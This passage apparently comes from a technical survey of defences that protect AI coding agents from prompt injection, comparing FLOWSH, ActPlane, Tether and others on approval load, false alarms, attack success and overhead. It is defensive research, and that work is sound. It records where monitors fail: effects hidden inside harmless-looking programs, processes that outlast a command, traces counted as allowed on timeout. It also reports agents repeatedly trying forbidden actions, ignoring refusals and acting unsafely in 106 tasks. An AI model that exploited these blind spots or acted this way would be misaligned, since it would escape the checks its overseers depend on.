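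A missed violation is an action that breaks the policy and takes effect without approval. A false alarm is a harmless action that the system blocks or asks about. If the policy requires the label T and the build script is labelled U, running the script without a prompt is a missed violation. A prompt about a stranger's harmless setting is arguably a false alarm, even though the system applied the policy correctly.

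Task completion is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the job. Tests need this measure because a system can avoid missing violations by blocking everything.

The fourth measure is approval load. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines it using *v*(τ), the number of tool calls in a run τ that the system cannot show to comply with the policy. Each of these calls would need approval.

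- **Approval load** is the sum of *v*(τ) over all completed runs. Dividing it by the number of completed runs gives approvals per completed task.
- **Completion within *k* approvals** is the share of all runs that finish the job with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*.

Suppose an agent completes three of four runs, making 0, 1 and 5 approval requests, and fails the other after making 9. The completed runs average 2 requests each. The agent completes 25% of runs with no approvals, 50% with at most one and 75% with no limit.

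Approval load excludes the 9 requests in the failed run. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiments, agents in most failed runs kept attempting forbidden actions without making progress, and a real user would soon have stopped them. But excluding failed runs makes a system that completes only the easy tasks look better than it is, so approval load means little without the completion rate.

Kolluri and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier comparisons, including those of FIDES. Researchers had compared protected agents that could not get approvals with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals, and this difference caused part of the apparent loss in completed tasks.

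The approval load also depends on how the agent plans. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia, which can see the labels and the policy and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement of the email can replace ten separate approvals. Prudentia reduced the approval load on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9. But a careless endorsement does more damage than a careless approval, because the endorsement covers everything in the email.

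### Testing with a fully controlled model

Language models sometimes ignore hostile instructions, so a weak defence can look effective because the model resisted the attack. To rule this out, *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for browser agents against a "Byzantine adversary". Once a model's input contains untrusted text, the adversary chooses the model's output, including any tool calls. The same applies to a second model that reads hidden text. The harness still works normally and checks every action, so an attack can succeed only if the defence allows it.

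The result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists persuasion, so it should still hold when the developer switches models. But it overstates how often attacks would succeed against a model that usually resists them.

In Zverev and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against their own system, SPIDES, which tracks labels on the parts of a web page. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against a defence that hides text written by a website's users, and between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against one that asks for approval when data crosses between websites.

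However, the adversary takes control only after the model has read untrusted text, so the test cannot show whether a system would catch the model's own mistakes or bad aims.

### How many approvals FLOWSH needs

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on two sets of tasks. The first is 17 knowledge tasks that they wrote, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar or sorting a project's issues. They made 19 attack cases from the 11 knowledge tasks that involve untrusted data. Eleven of the cases target files that a tool runs later, and eight target private data. The second set is Terminal-Bench, whose 89 tasks contain no attacks. With each defence, an agent using GPT-6.2 Sol attempted every task three times, for 51 knowledge runs and 267 Terminal-Bench runs.

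The researchers compared FLOWSH with four simpler defences:

- The lax sandbox allows every operation.
- The standard sandbox imitates Claude Code's restrictions on protected files and network addresses.
- The strict sandbox allows no file changes and connects only to package registries.
- Naive IFC labels the output of every shell command as untrusted and secret.

In the first experiment, each defence had to request approval for any action it could not guarantee to be safe. The lax sandbox, the standard sandbox and naive IFC therefore requested approval for every shell command. A simulated approver refused every action that an attack had influenced and allowed all others.

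| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed knowledge task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive IFC | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

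FLOWSH needed about one-sixth as many approvals as the lax sandbox on the knowledge tasks and less than one-twentieth as many on Terminal-Bench. Of its 181 completed Terminal-Bench runs, 152 needed no approval. But few developers approve every shell command. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, removes 84% of permission prompts, so a developer who already uses it would save fewer prompts by switching to FLOWSH.

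The results also depend on the starting labels. The Terminal-Bench task files and package registries all started as T. If the task files had started as U, a command that read one and then changed something outside the project would have needed approval. Many tasks involve installing software, so the average would probably have been well above 0.4.

On the knowledge tasks, all 52 approval requests in FLOWSH's completed runs came from tasks that combined untrusted data with private data. These tasks needed about 2.5 approvals each. The policy lets an agent write untrusted text to most project files and send public data anywhere. But an agent that has read both untrusted and private data in a session needs approval before contacting a server that isn't allowed to receive the private data. A project that used labels only to protect files would avoid these approval requests.

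But it would need other approvals. The experiment didn't include a developer later running an edited build script, so the figures omit the prompts a build system would add when it checks for U files.

FLOWSH completed four fewer knowledge runs and 26 fewer Terminal-Bench runs than the lax sandbox. Labels probably explain only part of the Terminal-Bench gap, since 21 of FLOWSH's failures came from its ban on processes that outlast a command. In the six failed knowledge runs, the agent was too cautious with material labeled U. It either didn't open a link it needed or cut off network access for software it had downloaded.

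### FLOWSH under attack, with and without an approver

No attack succeeded against any of the defences in the first experiment, because the simulated approver never made a mistake. The number of approval requests a person would have had to answer is more informative. In the attack runs, FLOWSH had made an average of 1.2 requests by the time the approver stopped the attack, compared with 4.1 for the lax sandbox. In 39 of the 45 FLOWSH runs in which hostile text reached the model, the first request concerned the attack.

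Real approvers are much less reliable. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic reports that its classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Kim and colleagues say they have not tested whether FLOWSH's information about effects and data sources helps people decide correctly.

In the second experiment, nobody was available to give approval. The two sandboxes that had asked before each command now let the agent work freely within their restrictions, while naive IFC and FLOWSH blocked anything they could not guarantee was safe.

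| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Naive IFC | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The totals differ because the researchers excluded runs in which the hostile text never reached a model. FLOWSH completed the most tasks of the three defences that stopped every attack. On the knowledge tasks, it completed all 24 runs that used only trusted data or only public data, but just 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and private data.

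Zero successes in 40 runs is weak statistical evidence by itself. Even if the runs were independent samples of all possible attacks, a true success rate of 7% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The runs also repeated at most 19 distinct cases. FLOWSH applies the same rule to any text labeled U, whatever the text contains, and this is a stronger reason to expect it to stop other attacks. That reason holds only if the labels are right and FLOWSH monitors every channel.

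### Violations inside programs that an agent starts

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on rules that real projects had written for their agents, such as running the tests before committing. They chose 38 rules from 15 projects, and a language model translated each one into ActPlane's rule language. Another model produced five traces (records of an agent's work) for each rule. Two complied with the rule and three violated it, for a total of 76 compliant traces and 114 violating ones.

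The researchers replayed each trace, then let the agent continue for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome. A violation counted as resolved if the agent went on to comply, and a false alarm meant the system had wrongly interfered with compliant work. The researchers checked 50 random judgments and those the judge had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with all of them.

| System | Violations resolved, out of 114 | False alarms, out of 76 |
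|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed patterns that match tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The systems that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly. When the forbidden effect happened inside a program with a harmless-looking name, their results fell to almost zero. ActPlane could still detect many of these violations because it follows the processes that a tool call starts. A build is similar in that the command looks ordinary and the script it runs produces the effects.

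Seventeen of ActPlane's 18 false alarms came from rules that the translating model had made too broad, so better label tracking would not have prevented them. Other rules were too narrow and missed violations. The researchers showed the model the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve, let it revise its rules once, and reran the same cases. ActPlane then resolved 26 of them. This is encouraging for a team that maintains its rules, but it doesn't show how the revised rules would perform on new work or whether they would cause more false alarms.

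The version of ActPlane without explanations detected 75.4% of violations, compared with 77.2% for the full system, but agents seldom complied after a refusal. It also had only one false alarm. Perhaps agents whose tasks broke no rules ignored refusals they could not interpret and finished anyway. If so, the false-alarm count depends partly on how agents react, as well as on how often ActPlane intervenes.

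In a separate test with 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane prevented the unsafe behavior in 78 of these tasks. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the unprotected agent had behaved safely.

### False alarms in recorded work

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recordings of agents doing system administration and software engineering, with the same policy rules for every task. Tether blocked something in 5 of 218 harmless recordings from the MonitoringBenchHonest benchmark (2.3%) and in 69 of 1,372 from LinuxArena (5.0%). It blocked all 344 harmful recordings that the researchers counted as within its scope.

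The 74 false alarms had three causes:

- In 50 recordings, the agent edited a protected file although the task did not ask for it, for example while installing a package.
- In 7, it contacted a server that the task description did not mention.
- In 17, a broad search opened files that the policy marked as sensitive or secret.

Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag the unrequested edits and undeclared servers, and suggest that it could ask the user instead of blocking. If they are right about those cases, only the 17 broad searches were clear errors, about 1% of the harmless recordings.

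The researchers also ran Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, on the same recordings. With its default instructions, auto mode raised 155 false alarms and missed 29 of the 344 harmful recordings. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it raised 55 false alarms, fewer than Tether, but missed 37 harmful recordings. Tether's advantage was therefore that it applied the policy consistently.

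Tether's perfect score on harmful recordings covers a limited set. Sistla and colleagues treated these as outside its scope or left them out:

- changes that are harmful only because of their content, such as bad code in a file that the agent may edit
- processes that continue after a command ends
- database operations
- recordings that they could not fully replay, including some in which the harm began only after the agent had finished.

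These limits matter for the build script. The agent is allowed to edit it, whether it is harmful depends on its content, and it takes effect after the session. The researchers counted 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest recordings and 22.1% of LinuxArena recordings as requiring a person or another model to judge content. A label check before the build could still stop an untrusted script without judging its content, but this experiment did not test one.

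The false-alarm rates may also be lower than a team would get on a new project. The researchers developed the policy by repeatedly testing drafts on benchmark recordings and refining rules that blocked too much harmless work. They also used each task's description to decide which files were sensitive and which servers were permitted. Both steps are reasonable, but a team would have to repeat them for its own tools and tasks.

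### Why labels spread too far

Tether's 17 broad searches are examples of over-tainting. The table gives an example of each cause in FLOWSH, assuming the context is T before the command runs. Kim and colleagues do not report how many approval requests each cause produced.

| Cause | Example | Correct label | FLOWSH's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command opens a file without reading it | A program opens the untrusted build script, closes it at once and writes a trusted list of tests | T for the list | U |
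| The whole command has one label | A command summarizes a stranger's attachment and separately reformats a trusted hook | U for the summary, T for the hook | U for both |
| FLOWSH ignores the order of file operations | A command updates a trusted editor task and then reads the untrusted build script | T for the editor task | U |

Recording actual reads would solve only part of the problem. Tether already observes reads, but a broad search reads every file, even if most contain no match.

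Sharing one label across a command penalizes agents that combine several jobs in one call. If the agent ran the two jobs in the second example as separate commands, and the harness hid the first command's output from the main model, the context and the reformatted hook would both stay T. This needs no change to FLOWSH, but the agent has to know why to separate the jobs, as Prudentia does with its policies.

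Kim and colleagues suggest recording the order of file accesses, so that a read could not affect the label of an earlier write. FLOWSH already takes account of order when it checks network requests.

Unnecessary U labels also spread to later files, so counting false alarms in short tasks can underestimate how many files are labeled U unnecessarily in a project that keeps its labels for months.

### Why the rates do not give a ranking

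ActPlane's false-alarm rate was 24%, and Tether's was 2.3% or 5.0%. For FLOWSH, one could instead use the share of completed Terminal-Bench runs that contained an approval request, which was 29 of 181, or 16%. These percentages do not show which system would interrupt a developer least, because the tests differ in almost every respect.

| | FLOWSH | ActPlane | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Completed runs with at least one approval request | Compliant traces that ended with wrongful interference | Harmless recordings that Tether blocked |
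| Harmless work | Command-line tasks | Traces close to breaking a rule | Ordinary administration and engineering tasks |
| Rules | One general policy about labels | 38 project rules that a model translated | One policy that the researchers refined on benchmark recordings |
| Can the agent change course? | Yes | Yes, for up to five steps | No |

ActPlane was tested on the hardest harmless tasks, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately included permitted actions near the limit of each rule and actions that resembled violations. Its false-alarm rate might be much lower in ordinary work. FLOWSH's 16% includes requests that a user could answer before the agent continued, whereas the agent in a Tether recording could not try again after a block.

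The results for missed violations are also hard to compare. Kim and colleagues let an adversary control the model, Zheng and colleagues measured whether an agent returned to compliance, and Sistla and colleagues replayed actions that an agent had already chosen. A fair comparison would give all three systems the same tasks, starting labels and policy. To cover agent-written files, it would also need to run those files later, in a second session or an ordinary build.

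### How many alarms would be real?

Violations are probably rare, so most alarms could be false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For example, if one run in 1,000 contains a violation, a system that detects every violation and also raises an alarm in 5% of harmless runs will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. Only about 2% of its alarms will be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses Bayes' theorem to make this argument about systems that search computer logs for break-ins. Let *V* mean that a run contains a violation and *A* that the system raises an alarm:

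*P*(*V* | *A*) = *P*(*V*) *P*(*A* | *V*) / [*P*(*V*) *P*(*A* | *V*) + *P*(not *V*) *P*(*A* | not *V*)]

In the example, this gives 0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02. People often overlook the base rate, *P*(*V*), and assume that an alarm from an accurate system is probably real.

No study has measured how often agents' sessions contain violations, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The next table shows how the answer changes with the base rate and the false-alarm rate, if the system misses nothing:

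| False-alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 run in 1,000 has a violation | Real alarms if 1 run in 100 has a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 17% |
| 2.3% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% |

Catching more violations hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. With a 5% false-alarm rate and one violation in 1,000 runs, about 1.5% of alarms would be real if the system missed a quarter of violations, and about 2% if it missed none. Reducing false alarms would do much more to let reviewers take an alarm seriously.

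In FLOWSH's attack tests, the first request usually concerned the attack because the researchers had placed one in every run. If only one run in 1,000 contained an attack and 16% of the others led to a request, fewer than 1% of the runs with requests would involve an attack.

Axelsson's example is a network with a million log records and two break-ins a day, where each break-in affects ten records. If the system wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it flags all 20 break-in records. Axelsson predicted that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate. This was a judgement rather than an experimental result, but Anthropic's testers did become less likely to block a dangerous command after many prompts.

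If each alarm takes two minutes to check, a team would spend about 100 minutes for every real violation, which may still be reasonable if the violation would have exposed the team's credentials. Keeping reviewers attentive through 50 false alarms is harder. When an untrusted build doesn't need credentials, running it without them avoids this problem, because a false alarm then interrupts nobody.

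Replacing the human reviewer with a model does not remove false alarms. If the classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the harness returns to manual approvals. Some of the classifier's false alarms therefore still lead to approval prompts for the user.

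## Measuring the overhead

Besides approval requests, integrity labels add four kinds of overhead: each operation takes longer, the whole task takes longer, the model processes more tokens, and somebody has to write and maintain the policy. It helps to measure these separately, because a system can make a single command ten times slower and still add little time to a task in which the agent mostly waits for the model.

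### Time per operation

Kim and colleagues timed nine small shell commands that read a file, changed a git setting, fetched a web page or combined these steps. They ran each command ten times without an agent. A command took 412 to 982 milliseconds in FLOWSH and 61 to 78 in the lax sandbox, which tracks nothing. These times include no waiting for approval, because FLOWSH automatically denied any forbidden file change.

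Most of the extra time goes into working out what the command read. FLOWSH processes the kernel's records of opened files and then starts another process inside the sandbox to read the labels stored with those files. If the command uses the network, FLOWSH does some of this work before sending each request. It also sets up the proxy connection and the staging layer again for every command. Kim and colleagues suggest preparing the sandbox in advance and running some steps in parallel, so a finished product could be faster.

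ActPlane has no sandbox to set up for each command, and its bit-string labels take only one quick operation in the kernel to combine. Its cost is a small delay at each system call. Zheng and colleagues measured the median times below in microseconds (µs, thousandths of a millisecond), using rules that never fired:

| Operation | Without ActPlane | With 32 rules | With 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
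| Create a process | 48.9 | 74.1 | 69.3 |
| Load a program into it | 248.3 | 314.9 | 317.0 |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Connect to a server | 0.58 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

Opening a file takes about 12 times as long with 32 rules and 23 times as long with 100, because ActPlane looks up the path and scans the rules. But even with 100 rules, it takes only about 14 microseconds.

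Commey reports that a ZTAC request that does no work takes a median of 4.0 ms. About 3.6 ms of this is authentication, mainly writing a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request after the broker restarts. The policy decision takes about 0.01 ms. Programs that the broker starts take 8.5 to 18.4 ms longer than they would without ZTAC. ZTAC doesn't track labels, so these figures are the overhead of its sandbox, path checks and secure records.

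Sistla and colleagues give no overhead figure for Tether, but they report that tracing noticeably slowed their experiments. Tether uses strace, a debugging tool that stops a program at every system call while another process inspects it. This probably adds much more overhead than ActPlane's checks inside the kernel, and the researchers suggest switching to kernel tracing. Slow tracing can also weaken security. In their tests, a recording counted as allowed if the tracing timed out. Only one harmful recording timed out, and Tether had already blocked it, but anyone who deploys such a system has to decide what happens to a command whose check takes too long.

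### Time per task

When Zheng and colleagues replayed 68 recorded tool actions with 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the total time. It added 6.5% to the time of a Linux kernel build on a 24-core computer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. The agent's work slowed down less than the build because an agent waits 2 to 10 seconds for each model response, so small delays at system calls add little to the total time, while a build makes system calls almost continuously.

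No rule fired in any of these runs. When one does, the agent has to read the refusal and try something else, which takes at least one more model response. That response takes far longer than the tracking, so the slowdown in practice probably depends mostly on how often rules fire.

For FLOWSH, Kim and colleagues measured complete tasks with a live model. Each cell gives the lax sandbox's figure and then FLOWSH's:

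| Tasks | Time | Tokens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tasks, with an approver | 52.0 s, 64.7 s (+25%) | 91,000, 141,000 (+55%) | 14.3, 17.9 (+25%) |
| Terminal-Bench, with an approver | 93.7 s, 125.5 s (+34%) | 45,000, 55,000 (+24%) | 10.8, 11.1 (+2%) |
| Knowledge tasks, no approver | 52.1 s, 63.4 s (+22%) | 83,000, 121,000 (+46%) | 13.5, 16.0 (+18%) |
| Terminal-Bench, no approver | 92.3 s, 107.8 s (+17%) | 43,000, 51,000 (+17%) | 10.8, 12.4 (+15%) |

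The delay measured for small commands explains only part of the 34% increase on Terminal-Bench. A completed task in the lax sandbox used about ten shell commands. FLOWSH delayed each small command by less than a second, so it should have added at most 9 seconds per task. It added 32, though the number of model calls hardly changed. One likely reason is that real commands, such as package installations, open many more files than the test commands did. The averages also cover only completed runs, and the two systems did not complete the same tasks.

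A simulated approver answered the requests, so these times leave out human delays. With a real person, FLOWSH might save time on Terminal-Bench, where it avoided about nine approval requests per task. If each request took a person more than about 3.5 seconds to answer, the time saved would exceed the 32 seconds FLOWSH added. This comparison applies only to a developer who would otherwise approve every command.

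### Extra tokens

FLOWSH's agent used 17% to 55% more tokens. With every model call, the harness sends instructions about labels and variables and descriptions of some additional tools. On the knowledge tasks with an approver, the average call was roughly a quarter longer and the agent made a quarter more calls, which together account for the 55% increase. The second model, which reads hidden text, added only 0.6 calls per run.

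The percentage would probably be lower in long sessions, where the conversation is much larger than the added instructions. The bill may also rise by a smaller percentage than the token count, because many model providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of each call.

The checks in ActPlane, Tether and ZTAC use no tokens because they don't involve a model, but the agent uses tokens when it reads a refusal and tries again.

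### A 40-call task and a 50,000-file build

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls and waits 5 seconds for the model before each one, for a total wait of 200 seconds. The table assumes each call adds as much overhead as in the published tests. For ActPlane, it also assumes each call starts one program and opens 100 files.

| System | What each call does | Added time per call | Added time for 40 calls |
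|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Starts a program that opens 100 files | 0.7 ms | 0.03 s |
| ZTAC | Reads a file through the broker | 4.0 ms | 0.16 s |
| ZTAC | Runs a short Python program | 18.4 ms | 0.74 s |
| FLOWSH | Runs a small shell command | 0.33 to 0.92 s | 13 to 37 s |

The measurements come from different computers, and ZTAC ran on macOS, so only large differences between the systems are meaningful. A developer would probably notice only FLOWSH's delay, which makes up 7% to 18% of the waiting time.

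Suppose a single command starts a build that opens 50,000 files. With 32 rules, ActPlane adds 6.3 µs to each open, or about 0.3 seconds in total. With 100 rules, it adds about 0.6 seconds. A large project can reopen the same files for each source file it compiles, but a million opens would add only about 6 seconds with 32 rules. These figures are processor time, which a parallel build divides among several cores.

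FLOWSH would set up its sandbox only once for the build, but it would have to process the record of every file open and look up every file's label. If this took 0.1 ms per file, it would add 5 seconds. The 0.1 ms figure is a guess, because the published test commands opened too few files to show how the overhead grows with the number of files.

ZTAC's broker can serve about 200 file reads a second to one agent, so 50,000 reads would take more than four minutes. Programs that the broker starts avoid this delay by reading files directly inside their sandbox. But before starting a program, the broker searches the whole project for files with more than one name, which takes longer as the project grows. Most builds would fail in ZTAC because they start other programs.

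FLOWSH's overhead therefore depends heavily on the number of commands, while ActPlane's depends on the number of system calls. An agent could save time in FLOWSH by combining several jobs in one command, but the resulting over-tainting could trigger an approval request that takes longer than the time saved.

### What finer labels cost

All of these systems track whole files, processes or commands. TaintDroid (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010), a system for Android phones, follows individual variables inside apps. It was designed to detect apps that leaked private data, but integrity labels could spread the same way. TaintDroid added 14% to the running time of a processor-heavy test and about 4.4% to memory use, while tracking up to 32 labels for each piece of data.

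Finer labels add more overhead because the software has to store more of them and update them more often. When a program opens a one-megabyte file, a file-level tracker looks up one label. A byte-level tracker has to keep about a million labels and do extra work whenever the program copies or combines any of those bytes. Enck and colleagues cite slowdowns of 2 to 20 times for tracking every processor instruction, in addition to the overhead of emulating the processor.

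TaintDroid is faster because it adds label updates to an interpreter that Android apps already ran inside. It also tracks more coarsely where it can, with one label per message between apps and one per file. The programs in a build don't share an interpreter like this. *libdft* (Kemerlis, Portokalidis and colleagues) describes a reusable framework that follows tagged data through ordinary programs as they run, which is closer to what a build needs. But at the slowdowns for instruction-level tracking, a one-minute build would take between 2 and 20 minutes.

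Finer labels would remove some false alarms, such as the 17 that Tether raised over broad searches. A byte-level tracker could often show that a search printed nothing from the sensitive files it opened. Removing all 17 alarms would cut Tether's overall false-alarm rate from 4.7% to 3.6%.

Instruction-level tracking can also cause false alarms. If the tracker wrongly labels the stack pointer, which a program uses to find much of its working data, the label can spread to almost everything. Instruction-level tracking can miss untrusted influence too. For example, a program might read a stranger's setting and write "on" or "off" depending on its value. A tracker that follows only copied and combined data would leave the output trusted, because the program copied no text from the setting.

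A correct label is not enough to decide whether a flow is acceptable. TaintDroid correctly flagged 105 cases in which apps sent private data over the network, but Enck and colleagues judged 37 of them clearly legitimate.

### Writing and maintaining the policy

A language model can write policy rules cheaply. Zheng and colleagues collected 607 enforceable instructions from software projects' instruction files for agents and had an agent translate them into ActPlane rules. This took 34 minutes and cost $0.028 per instruction, or about $17 in total. They estimate that an engineer would cost roughly $11 per rule. All the translations compiled, and only two needed a second attempt.

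A rule that compiles can still be too broad or too narrow, as many were in ActPlane's benchmark. The low price of writing a rule also leaves out human review. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spent two minutes checking each rule, the review would cost $2 per rule, about 70 times as much as writing it.

Rules also need maintenance. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,127 instructions that software could check by observing files, commands or network connections. Only 26.4% specified everything a rule would need. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs the tests, so a team would have to update those rules when the project changed. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task. In a separate test with 21 coding tasks, an agent made 110 rule changes while working, or about five per task.

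Kim and colleagues try to limit this work by giving FLOWSH only settings for paths, servers and labels. They argue that this leaves less room for mistakes than a general rule language. But these settings cannot express rules such as requiring tests to run before a commit.

Sistla and colleagues needed 24 rules and many lists of exceptions for Tether's benchmark policy. They compare the work to the roughly five-year effort to write practical policies for SELinux, a Linux security system. They used a language model to propose and revise the rules.

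They also proved seven properties of the final policy in Lean. One is that an agent that has read untrusted data can no longer change protected files, apart from certain cache files. The proof covers action sequences of any length, so it can catch a gap between rules that testing might miss. But it takes the list of protected files as given, so if nobody has added the build script, the proof still succeeds and the script remains unprotected.
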